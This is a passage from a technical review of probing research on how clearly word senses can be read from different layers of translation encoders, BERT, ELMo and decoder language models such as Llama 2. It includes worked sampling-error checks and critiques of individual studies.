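where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the medians of clusters $i$ and $j$, and $d'(k)$ is the largest distance between any two points in cluster $k$. A high value means compact clusters that lie far apart. The Davies–Bouldin index is

$$DB = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_i+\sigma_j}{d(c_i,c_j)}$$

where $n$ is the number of clusters, $c_i$ is the median of cluster $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of its points from that median. Here a low value is good.

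Suppose one sense of a word has uses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and another has uses at 10, 11 and 12. The medians are 10 apart and each cluster is 2 wide, so the Dunn index is 5 and the Davies–Bouldin index is about 0.13. If the use at 2 moves to 9, the Dunn index drops to 1.1 and the Davies–Bouldin index rises to 0.37. A single stray use can sharply lower the Dunn index because it depends on the widest cluster.

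Neither index showed a general trend from one layer to four. Translation accuracy for the individual senses of "like" and "right" did not rise steadily with depth either. But the two main directions of variation need not have anything to do with word sense, as Marvin and Koehn point out themselves. Their last experiment therefore used the full vectors. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes with the widest margin it can find, on 80% of the examples and tested it on the remaining 20%. In this table of its accuracies, the second column follows from their sentence counts:

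| Word | Share of the commonest sense | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| last | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| like | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| case | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Average, as printed | – | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The printed averages differ from the plain means of the four rows, which are 0.74, 0.85, 0.81 and 0.70. In both sets, two layers do best and four do slightly worse than one.

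Marvin and Koehn conclude that their results "hint" that standard encoder layers do not capture enough of the sentence to disambiguate words well. They call the study preliminary and list its limitations. They had few sentences, because hand-labelling is expensive, and only four words, and something peculiar to "right" might explain the mixed results. The systems might also disambiguate words in the decoder. Tang and colleagues (2019) later tested this possibility on their own systems and concluded that the encoder does most of the disambiguation.

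Another possible limitation is that Marvin and Koehn's encoders read only from left to right. They describe an encoder that reads in both directions, but they also report that they changed only the number of layers from the OpenNMT toolkit's default settings. Two pages of the toolkit's documentation, OpenNMT's *Train* and OpenNMT's *Models*, give a plain recurrent encoder as the default and a bidirectional one as a separate option, though the pages may describe different versions from the one Marvin and Koehn used. If their version had the same default, the vector for "right" in "right now" or "the right to vote" could not reflect the next word at any depth, and extra layers would have had less context to work with.

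### How much 82 test sentences can show

The test set for "right" is very small. Marvin and Koehn print only the accuracies, but these fit 7, 10, 9 and 7 correct answers out of 16. A fifth of the 75 usable sentences would be 15, which does not fit, so they may have left the six unclear sentences in for this experiment. Either way, the best system answered only about three more sentences correctly than the worst on "right".

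The results for "last" are odd in another way. One sense accounts for 91 of its 97 usable sentences, so always choosing that sense would be right about 94% of the time. The classifier scored only 0.84 on the one-layer and four-layer systems, which is consistent with 16 correct answers out of 19. Always choosing the common sense would score that low only if at least three of the six rare sentences were in the test set, which would happen in fewer than one in ten random splits. The four-layer system's score of 0.57 on "case" is also below the share of that word's most common sense.

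A probe that does worse than a fixed guess is poor evidence about the encoder. The more likely cause of the low score is too little training data. If Marvin and Koehn fitted one classifier per word, as seems likely from the fractions, they trained each on about 56 to 134 sentences, and some senses appeared only once in the whole collection.

The sampling error puts a number on the problem. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent test items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A fifth of 410 sentences is 82, and with an accuracy of 0.8 this gives

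$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{82}} \approx 0.044$$

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 9 points either way, and about 12 points for the difference between two systems. The four-layer system scored 2 points below the one-layer system, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 10. A gain of a few points, which is what Tang and colleagues found above layer 1, would be too small to detect.

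One gap, the 14-point drop from two layers to four, does exceed the margin. But it is the largest gap among six possible comparisons, and one of the six could well be that large by chance. Comparing the systems sentence by sentence would be more sensitive, if the individual answers were available.

With 5,000 test instances and an accuracy of 95%, the same formula gives a margin of about 0.6 points for Tang and colleagues' result. The true margin is somewhat wider because several instances can come from one sentence, but it is still far below 9 points. Their test also covers about 35 German nouns (84 senses at 2.4 per noun). The number of words tested matters as much as the number of sentences, because a thousand more sentences with "right" would make the figure for "right" more precise without showing whether other words behave the same way.

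### Layers of one network and networks of different depth

Tang and colleagues give two reasons why their results conflict with Marvin and Koehn's. They trained their German–English probe on about 40,000 instances, while Marvin and Koehn had 426 sentences in all. They also compared the layers of a single network, while Marvin and Koehn compared the top layers of four separately trained networks.

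The second reason is that the two comparisons measure different things. Probing each layer of one network shows at which layer a word's sense becomes readable. Comparing the top layers of separate networks shows whether a deeper encoder gives the decoder a better final vector. A one-layer encoder has to do all its disambiguation in that layer, while a four-layer encoder can spread the work across its layers. If the one-layer encoder scored 90 and the layers of the four-layer encoder scored 75, 83, 88 and 90, scores would rise steeply within the deeper encoder, but the top layers of the two encoders would score the same.

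Belinkov and colleagues made both comparisons with the same task and the same probe. These are their accuracies on semantic tags for left-to-right encoders, averaged over the five foreign target languages:

| Encoder | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 82.0 | 88.5 | 88.7 | – | – |
| 3 layers | 81.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.4 | – |
| 4 layers | 81.8 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |

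The top layer scores best in each encoder, but its score drops slightly as the encoders get deeper. Even the first layer of the two-layer encoder beats the top layer of the four-layer one. So higher scores in higher layers do not mean that adding layers helps. Layer 1 also scores lower in deeper encoders, as expected if some of the processing moves to later layers. The test set has about 265,000 words, so the sampling error is roughly a tenth of a point, but retraining the networks might change the scores by more than that.

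Depth can seem to help with grammar when encoders of different depths are compared, yet seem to hurt when layers within one encoder are compared. In *Understanding Pure Character-Based Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2020) trained Finnish–English systems that read single characters, with either four or seven encoder layers. They probed for six grammatical features, including number and grammatical case. The top layer of the seven-layer encoder beat the top layer of the four-layer encoder on five of the six. Within the seven-layer encoder, however, accuracy was typically highest at layer 1 and tended to fall from there.

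Marvin and Koehn's result therefore does not contradict a rising layer curve, even if we take their numbers at face value. It bears on the value of adding layers, and there it fits their translation scores. The four systems scored 23.84, 23.71, 23.77 and 23.94 on BLEU. If the deeper systems translated no better, their top layers had no obvious reason to be much better at separating senses. (BLEU covers whole texts, so it could miss a modest improvement on a few ambiguous words.)

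Other studies from the same period had mixed results on whether deeper encoders improve recurrent translation systems. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) tested encoders with up to eight layers and found no clear evidence that more than two are necessary. In *Deep Architectures for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), however, deep encoders scored 0.5 to 1.2 BLEU points higher than a shallow baseline. All of those systems used layer normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer and also helped the baseline.

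Part of the disagreement probably arises because deep networks are hard to train. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely with six, and very poorly beyond eight. Google's engineers got eight layers to work by using residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. *Training Deeper Neural Machine Translation Models with Transparent Attention* (2018) describes encoders two to three times deeper than usual, both Transformers and bidirectional recurrent networks. The standard Transformer failed to train at that depth, but changing the attention mechanism made training possible and brought consistent gains.

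Similar results from networks of different depth may therefore mean only that the deeper ones were harder to train. Marvin and Koehn stopped at four layers, where plain stacks still work, and their BLEU scores rule out an outright training failure, but their deeper networks may still have trained somewhat less well.

None of these objections changes how large the gain from the first layer is. Tang and colleagues (2019) themselves state that most of the information relevant to disambiguation is already in the first encoder layer. In the four-layer encoders that Belinkov and colleagues tested, layer 1 accounts for 6.0 of the 6.4 points gained between the embeddings and the top layer. When the encoders read in both directions, it accounts for 9.4 of 10.0 points, so its share is about 94% in both cases.

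Whether the layers above the first add little depends on how the gain is measured. Half a point on semantic tags is small by any measure, but a rise in accuracy from 94% to 97% halves the number of errors, and the cases that need a second or third layer may be the ones where disambiguation is hard. The average gain also hides differences between words. In the higher layers of the translation encoders, accuracy improved most for joining words such as "after".

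### Flat curves in other encoders

Recurrent language models give the view better support than Marvin and Koehn's data do. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran linear probes on every layer of several networks, including a version of ELMo with four recurrent layers. Besides semantic tags, they tested the senses of prepositions. In "I was booked for 2 nights at this hotel in Oct 2007", the word "for" introduces a duration, "at" a place and "in" a time. The probe has to name the role from the preposition's vector alone. The table compares the four-layer ELMo with the lower layers of the twelve-layer BERT:

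| Layer | Semantic tags, ELMo | Semantic tags, BERT | Preposition roles, ELMo | Preposition roles, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 50.9 |
| 2 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| 3 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| 4 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 73.5 | 66.2 |

In ELMo, all of the gain comes at layer 1, and scores fall slightly in the layers above it. The loss on prepositions is too small to take seriously. The scores move in steps of about 0.22 points, which fits a test set of 456 prepositions. If the set is that size, the difference between layers 1 and 4 is six prepositions, and the gain at layer 1 is 158.

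Adding layers to the network also makes little difference. The best layers of the two-layer and four-layer ELMo both average 81.58 over ten test scores, and Liu and colleagues call the two networks "essentially even".

BERT needs more layers than a recurrent encoder to reach its best scores. Its score on semantic tags rises until layer 6, and its score on preposition roles rises until layer 8, where it reaches 79.6. One plausible reason is that a recurrent layer computes each state from the state of the neighbouring word, which already contains context. It can therefore build on its own results as it moves along the sentence, while a self-attention layer combines its inputs only once. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also tested a six-layer Transformer version of ELMo, and its score on semantic tags is highest at layer 1, at 93.8. Its score on preposition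 roles does rise, from 65.1 at layer 1 to 72.8 at layer 4.

Even in ELMo, scores are not flat across layers for every kind of meaning. In the two-layer network, scores for semantic tagging drop by 1.4 points from the first layer to the second, while scores for the WordNet senses that Peters and colleagues tested rise by 1.6. Semantic tags depend less on context than word senses do, so a vector that changes little from sentence to sentence may be good enough for tagging but too coarse to distinguish the senses of "play".

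Liu and colleagues attribute the early peak in recurrent networks to the training task. They retrained ELMo's word predictor on each layer in turn and found that it generally performed better on the higher recurrent layers. A vector of fixed size can hold only limited information, so in their account information that helps predict neighbouring words displaces more general information. They think it more likely that some kinds of meaning appear in higher layers because they happen to be useful for the training task than because those layers are there to represent meaning.

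For BERT, accuracy can look similar across layers because of the test data. Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, trained linear probes on three parts of each of BERT's twelve layers, and the results differed across three datasets. On short, uniform sentences such as "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", probes of the middle and upper layers did best. On longer sentences from news and Wikipedia, accuracy was about the same everywhere. On a subset of these longer sentences with one sentence per sense, the probes failed at every layer.

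Vijayakumar and colleagues suspect that the result is flat because sense frequencies are uneven and the dataset is larger. This is plausible, since a probe can score well at any layer by learning which sense of each word is common, much as in Marvin and Koehn's data for "last". The failure with one sentence per sense may simply come from how they split the data, with 80% of the sentences in training and 20% in testing. If every sense has its own label and only one sentence, the labels in the test set never occur in training, so no probe could predict them correctly.

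They also cite a 2020 study by Zhao and co-authors, who found that BERT's lower layers do most to interpret a word in context and that the top layer adds little. An example in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) suggests something similar. The method breaks hidden states down into a small number of recurring directions and lists the words that activate each direction most. For one direction, the list at layer 0 contains "left" in several senses. By layer 2 most of the entries mean leaving or exiting, and by layer 4 all of them do. This shows that a Transformer can finish separating a sense early, at least when the sense is easy to spot. Here grammar helps, because "left" is a verb when it means leaving but not when it means the opposite of right.

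*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma-12B, a current decoder-only model, later layers never outperformed early ones on a standard word-sense test. Researchers trained linear probes on the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor. Accuracy fell in the middle of the network and partly recovered later. The paper attributes this pattern to the higher layers' vectors, which increasingly represent the whole text so far at the expense of the individual word. The choice of senses may also have favoured the early layers, because when only one sense of a word is among the 1,000, a probe can pick the right sense just by identifying the word.

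A flat curve is unusual among Transformer encoders. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarizes research on word meaning as showing that later layers are typically more informative in encoders, in contrast to a decoder such as Llama-2.

### Encoders that read single characters

The number of useful layers also depends on the encoder's input. An encoder that reads whole words or word pieces starts with learned vectors that already encode much about a word's possible meanings, whereas one that reads single characters must first build a representation of the word from them.

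The Finnish–English study by Tang, Sennrich and Nivre compares the two cases directly. They trained a seven-layer recurrent encoder on characters and another of the same depth on subwords, which are frequent words and word pieces, using the same 2.1 million sentence pairs. Only the bottom layer of each encoder is bidirectional. The probe works as in their German study. It has 6,325 training instances and 1,000 test instances, and the results are averages over five training runs. Since a word has several vectors in these encoders, one for each character or piece, the comparison here uses the first:

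| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 74.3 | 81.9 | 83.0 |
| Subwords | 84.4 | 85.7 | 83.7 |

With 1,000 test items, the margin of sampling error is a little over 2 points for a single score and about 3 for the difference between two scores. Any differences between the subword encoder's layers are therefore too small for this test to detect. The character encoder's gain of 7.6 points between layers 1 and 3 is much too large to be sampling error, but its later gain of 1.1 points could be. By layer 7, the two encoders' scores are nearly the same.

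Tang and colleagues (2020) suggest that the vector for a word's first character needs several layers to take on the word's basic meaning and further layers to settle on its meaning in context. They use this to explain why earlier character-based systems with few layers translated poorly. Their own BLEU scores are consistent with this explanation. The four-layer character system scores 16.3, the subword system 16.9, and the seven-layer character system 17.2.

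The shape of the curve depends somewhat on how the characters' vectors are combined. When Tang and colleagues passed all the characters' states through a small recurrent network with random, untrained weights, accuracy rose from 74.7 at layer 1 to 83.9 at layer 3, then fell to 82.9 at layer 5. The steep early rise remains, so it does not come from using the first character alone.

Changing the type of text affected accuracy far more than changing the layer did. Tang and colleagues trained the probes on text from news and books. When they tested the probes on film subtitles, the best accuracy fell from 83.9% to 45.7% for the character encoder and from 85.7% to 49.1% for the subword encoder.

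## The view that meaning is clearest below the top layer and then fades

On the third view, a word's meaning is easiest to read from a layer below the top and becomes harder to read in the layers above it. Most of the evidence comes from decoder-only language models such as Llama 2, whose basic training task is to predict the next word. The usual explanation starts with how such a model uses its last layer.

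### Understanding first, then predicting

In a decoder-only model, the output layer turns the top state at "bank" into a probability for every word that could come next, and nothing else uses that state. Later words can attend to "bank", but each layer's attention works on states from the layer below, so the top state never reaches them. A lower state contributes to the prediction at its own position and also supplies later words with information about "bank". The closer a state is to the top, the fewer layers remain in which later words can use it.

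On this account, the lower layers compute the meaning of the current word, and the upper layers overwrite it with a prediction of the next one. "The river bank" and "the river shore" could both be followed by "was" or "and", so the top layer can predict the next word without distinguishing "bank" from "shore".

Voita and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation. They trained the same Transformer design on three tasks: translation, next-word prediction, and BERT's task of restoring masked words. They then estimated how much information a word's vector contains about which word it is. To do this, they collected vectors from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and word.

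In the next-word model, information about the current word fell from layer to layer while information about the next word grew. In the masked-word model, information about the current word fell at first and rose again in the top two layers, where the network has to predict the word at that position. The translation encoder lost much less information about the current word than the next-word model did.

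These measurements concern a word's identity, not its sense, and the argument is weaker for sense. Knowing that a "bank" is a financial one makes "account" more likely to come next and "of the river" less likely, so keeping the sense up to the top layer can help a model predict the next word. Keeping details that do not affect the next word has no such benefit. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoders almost never give two different texts the same state, so information that fades is still present but harder to read.

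### Llama 2 and the repeated sentence

In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation on word meaning. They ran the Word-in-Context test on each of Llama 2's 32 layers without training a classifier. For each pair of sentences, they computed the cosine similarity between the target word's two vectors and answered "same meaning" if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold separately for every layer on 638 development pairs and measured accuracy on 1,400 test pairs. In one of their setups the best threshold was 0.95 at layer 0 and 0.20 at layer 11, so a single threshold would have failed. They also standardised the vectors to reduce the effect of anisotropy.

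Because a decoder cannot look ahead, it gives "bank" identical vectors in "the bank of the river" and "the bank to save money", and no probe could tell them apart. Liu, Kong and colleagues dealt with this by using three input formats:

- **Base:** the sentence appears once, and the vector comes from the target word.
- **Repeat:** the sentence appears twice in a row, and the vector comes from the target word in the second copy. From there the model can attend to the whole first copy, including "river".
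- **Prompt:** the input asks what the word means in the sentence, "in one word", and ends with a colon. The vector comes from the colon, where the model is about to produce its answer.

The table gives the best layer and accuracy for each format, with BERT-large, the 24-layer BERT, for comparison:

| Model and input | Best layer | Accuracy | Best layer, vectors not standardised | Accuracy, vectors not standardised |
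|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 12 | 62.9 | 6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2, repeat | 7 | 68.4 | 8 | 64.6 |
| Llama 2, prompt | 20 | 69.2 | 23 | 68.9 |
| BERT-large | 22 | 71.0 | 23 | 67.8 |

Repeating the sentence adds 5.5 points, which is more than the sampling margin of about 3.5 points for a difference between two scores on 1,400 test pairs. The gain is therefore probably real, and much of the base format's weakness comes from missing context. The gaps between repeat, prompt and BERT-large are all within the margin.

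Where accuracy peaks matters more for the third view. When the vector comes from the target word itself, accuracy rises through Llama 2's lower layers and falls in the higher ones, with or without repetition. BERT-large does best near the top. Llama 2's exact peak is uncertain in the base format, because standardising the vectors moves it from layer 6 to layer 12, but both layers are well below the middle.

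Repetition may make the decline steeper than in ordinary text. In the second copy, the model can predict the next word by copying it from the first, so it hardly needs the meaning of "bank". But repetition cannot be the whole cause, because the base format also shows a decline.

Liu, Kong and colleagues also tested the vector of the word before the target. In the repeated phrase, they used the vector at the "the" that opens the second copy to judge the meaning of the "bank" that follows. Accuracy rose with depth for this vector, but rose and then fell for the vector at "bank". They explain this as a shift from understanding to prediction. In the lower layers, the vector at "the" represents "the", and in the upper layers it represents the word the model predicts next, which is "bank". In the upper layers, the vector at "bank" likewise represents the next word, "of".

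The result fits this explanation but also allows another. Both sentences of a pair contain the same target word, so the vector at "the" must encode more than the prediction "bank" to help compare meanings. It could encode the sense of "bank", or the general topic of the sentence, which upper-layer vectors might pick up at every position. Testing a word that does not come just before the target could help separate these possibilities. If that word's vector improved with depth as much as the vector at "the", the prediction of "bank" would not be the reason for the improvement.

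The vector for the colon in the prompt format also gets better with depth, which supports the explanation in a similar way. Liu, Kong and colleagues call this rise monotonic, but the best score is at layer 20 of 32, so accuracy must level off or dip slightly in the layers above it. They acknowledge that they tested only one large language model and only English.

### Ambiguous words in other decoders

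A larger Llama 2 model also separates word senses most clearly in its early layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measures this separation with an index based on cosine similarity, where lower values mean clearer separation. In the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, the index falls from 0.91 at layer 0 to 0.26 at layer 10, about a quarter of the way through the network and close to where the repeated sentences gave their best result. It then climbs to 0.48 by layer 20. In Pythia-12B, another decoder, the lowest reported value is 0.36 at layer 15, and the index rises to 0.42 by layer 20.

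GPT-2 does not fit the explanation well. It is also trained to predict the next word, yet in both sizes the lowest value is at or near the top layer (0.29 at layer 11 in the 12-layer version and 0.27 at layer 23 in the 24-layer one). Training on next-word prediction evidently does not necessarily make a word's senses less distinct again in the upper layers.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared three decoders of very different sizes. They used words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words whose newer meaning grew out of an older one, such as "mouse". For each word they wrote two sentences and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between its two vectors at every layer. These are their results for the words with unrelated meanings, as means for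 GPT-2 and medians for the other two:

| Model | Layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The distance peaks in the middle layers in all three. Scott and colleagues drew the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after a first look at the data, which makes the pattern look a little tidier than it would if they had set the boundaries beforehand.

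A bigger problem is that the two sentences differ in much more than the sense of one word. A word's vectors would also move apart in two unrelated sentences that use it in the same sense. For Llama, Scott and colleagues ran a control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", where "cat" means the same in both. The control distance also peaks in the middle, with medians of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19. Subtracting these from the Llama row leaves 0.37, 0.32 and 0.29, values that fall from the start. This rough calculation suggests that the middle peak in Llama is not specific to word sense. Pairs of different sentences that use a word in the same sense would make a better control.

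Scott and colleagues think the late layers keep the distinction. The next-word predictions based on the two vectors move further apart even as the vectors themselves move closer together. They also ran the model on one sentence and replaced the target word's vector at one layer with the vector from the other sentence. When they did this in a late layer, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the other sentence.

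That effect is less impressive than its size suggests. The output layer computes its prediction directly from the top state, so replacing a late-layer state at the position where the prediction is made must also change the prediction to the other one. Different predictions may not reflect different senses either, because grammar also affects the next word.

The experiment does show why cosine distance can mislead. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet an output layer that depends mainly on the second number would make opposite predictions from them. The late fall in these curves may therefore mean that the senses are now encoded in directions that contribute little to the cosine, where a trained probe could still find them.

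### Embedding tasks and the dip in entropy

The broadest evidence for intermediate layers concerns whole texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) turned texts into vectors with every layer of several models and compared the layers on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten tasks involve classifying texts, for example by what a bank customer is asking. Nine involve rating how similar two sentences are. The rest involve grouping texts by topic, ranking candidate texts, or deciding whether two texts match.

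In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. Because the comparison is between the best of many layers and one fixed layer, a 2% gain could be partly due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 16% gain.

To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how widely a text's vectors spread out at each layer. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each word or word piece of the text, and let $K = ZZ^\top$ contain the dot products between all pairs of rows. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of their main directions, and $\text{tr}(K)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. The matrix-based entropy is

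$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\text{tr}(K)}\right)^\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting that determines how much the smaller directions count. Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit $\alpha \to 1$. With $p_i = \lambda_i/\text{tr}(K)$, this is the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

If a text has four words whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, each direction has a share of one quarter and the entropy is 2 bits. If all four vectors point the same way, one direction has the whole share and the entropy is 0. Skean and colleagues call a layer with low entropy "compressed".

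In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models and grows during training. BERT's entropy stays high and changes only mildly from layer to layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that a next-word model filters out detail in its middle layers, and that its vectors are most useful where they balance keeping information with discarding it.

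They found a parallel in image models. One that predicts the next patch has both the dip and a peak in the middle, while four that learn in other ways improve steadily up to the last layer. They conclude that predicting the next item causes the compression, whether the items are words or patches.

Two findings weaken the link between compression and useful vectors. First, in the study itself, BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final layer, although the model's entropy hardly dips. Second, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the entropy dip mainly to a single vector, the one for the marker that opens the text. In the middle layers of many decoders, this vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others.

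One long vector is enough to push the entropy towards zero. If the first of four vectors at right angles grows from length 1 to length 100, the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.004, although the other three are as distinct as before. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed this cause in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward network's contribution to the opening vector. That vector then stayed about as long as the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02 as it normally does. The dip is therefore a poor measure of how much information the vectors of the actual words have lost. Rerunning the embedding tasks on the altered model would show whether the compression helps.

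The finding of a mid-depth peak held up better. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks on larger decoders and found the best results between 25% and 75% of the way up, where they were 10 to 20% better than in early or late layers. But next-word prediction kept improving up to the top layer.

They found the same contrast on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes did best in the middle layers and worse above them. When the researchers applied the model's own output layer to each layer, its answers mostly did not improve until about halfway up, then improved steadily. This fits the idea that the upper layers turn information into a form that suits the output rather than a probe.

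### A weak region in the middle

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the middle layers in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, the source of the Gemma result on word senses. They suspected that a layer can seem to capture meaning when it mostly reflects which words two texts share, so they built a test that pits shared meaning against shared words.

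Each item in the test consists of three sentences. For the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor is the anchor with "outside" in place of "inside". The distractor shares nearly all its words with the anchor but means something else. A layer passes if it places the anchor $a$ closer to the paraphrase $p$ than either of them is to the distractor $d$:

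$$\text{dist}(a,p) < \min\{\text{dist}(a,d),\ \text{dist}(p,d)\}$$

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, since any of the three distances could be the smallest. The items came from two collections. In one, most distractors change the person or thing a statement is about. In the other, which has 4,752 items, the distractors change objects, attributes or relations, as in the motorcycle example.

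Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, both as plain next-word predictors and after training to follow instructions, and two models trained specifically for text embedding. Shared words caused some errors in every model at every layer. When the sentence vector was the average over all words, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and recovered above them. When it was the last word's vector, the success rate stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. The plain and instruction-trained models did about equally well up to the middle layers, after which the instruction-trained ones improved faster. The embedding models were almost perfect on the first collection but did worse on the second when only an attribute or a relation changed.

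The loss of meaning in the middle layers would make sense if they kept the wording instead. To test this, Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to recover the word or word piece at each position. The probe applies a linear map to the hidden state and picks the entry in the model's input vocabulary whose vector is closest in direction. It did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then improved somewhat before getting worse again near the top. The wording was hardest to recover at about the depth where shared words did the most damage.

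Scores on MTEB classification, retrieval and sentence similarity tasks followed a similar pattern, rising in the lower layers, dropping in the middle and recovering near the top. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that both wording and meaning are hard to read from layers roughly 40% to 60% of the way up. The best layers for meaning are usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

The partial recovery of the wording doesn't fit a simple version of the understand-then-predict account. If the upper layers only replaced the current word with the next one, the current word should become steadily harder to identify, as it did in the small next-word model that Voita and colleagues trained. Only the decline near the very top fits the account directly. Perhaps the middle layers store the word in a form that the probe detects poorly, and later layers return it to a form closer to the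 input. A probe that compares states with the input vocabulary would be sensitive to this change.

### What the two studies disagree about

Skean et al. and Rizwan et al. agree that the final layer is often not the best one for representing a text. That claim holds whether the best layer is at 50% or 90% of the depth. They disagree about the middle layers, where Skean et al. find the most useful vectors and Rizwan et al. find some of the weakest.

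The choice of tasks explains little of this. Ten tasks appear in both studies, including classification and sentence-similarity tasks, two types on which Rizwan and colleagues see the dip. They report that scores for ranking candidate texts stay about the same at all depths and that scores for grouping texts by topic generally rise with depth. An average over many tasks therefore depends on the mix, but neither flat nor rising scores would produce a peak in the middle.

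Differences between the models probably matter more. The embedding models that Rizwan and colleagues tested produce their embeddings at the last layer, so their best layers would naturally be near the top. Instruction training also improved the upper half more than the lower half. Neither factor applies to the plain versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Size alone is an unlikely cause, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found mid-depth peaks in larger decoders. The model family may still matter. The ranges also overlap, so a curve could peak at 35% of the depth, within the 25% to 75% range for peaks, and dip at 50%, within the 40% to 60% range for dips.

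Pooling, the step that combines the word vectors into one vector for the text, could also contribute. On the MTEB tasks, Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors for the plain and instruction-trained models but used the vector at the last position for the embedding models. Their sentence test shows that the choice of pooling method can turn a dip into a plateau.

Averaging can go wrong where the opening vector is huge. Call this vector $c$ and the sum of all the other vectors $s$. If the average includes $c$, then scaling it to length 1, as the sentence test does, gives

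$$\frac{c+s}{\lVert c+s\rVert} \approx \frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert} + \frac{s}{\lVert c\rVert}$$

apart from the small part of $s$ that points along $c$. Since $c$ is the same for every sentence, two sentences now differ by the sum of their word vectors and no longer by the average. A sum depends on the number of words. The motorcycle anchor and its distractor both have eight words, but the paraphrase has six, so the difference in length would count against the paraphrase for reasons that have nothing to do with meaning.

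This could deepen the dip in the middle layers, where the opening vector is longest, but it cannot explain the whole dip, because the probe for wording also did worst there and it uses one position at a time rather than an average. Leaving the opening marker out of the average would show how much of the dip remains.

Entropy does not resolve the disagreement either. Rizwan and colleagues find that their weak region coincides with the low point of entropy and the start of its recovery, where Skean and colleagues would expect the best vectors. But one of the embedding models, a version of Gemma 3 in which every position can attend to the whole text, has a similar weak region even though its entropy stays roughly constant.

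These sentence-level scores are only indirect evidence about single words. A classifier can label a text as a complaint about a lost card without determining the sense of each word, and an average over twenty words may hide a change in one of them. In Gemma, for example, the best layers for most of the sentence tasks were near the top, but no later layer beat the early ones on the word-sense test.

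For single words, the evidence for this view therefore comes mainly from Llama 2. In its upper layers, the target word's vector becomes less useful for comparing meanings, even when the model has already processed the whole sentence. GPT-2 peaks late and BERT-large's best layer is near the top, so it is hard to extend the Llama 2 result to all decoders, let alone to encoders.

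## Whether the model and its training decide the shape of the curve

Llama 2, GPT-2 and BERT gave curves of different shapes, but the studies behind those curves also used different words, tests and probes. Isolating the network's effect requires changing the network while keeping everything else the same. For word senses, *LMMS Reloaded* comes closest to this. It applied one nearest-neighbour probe to every layer of 14 Transformer encoders, and the curves still differed. However, the encoders were ready-made and differed from each other in several ways at once, so it is harder to say why their curves differ.

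### Fourteen encoders and one probe

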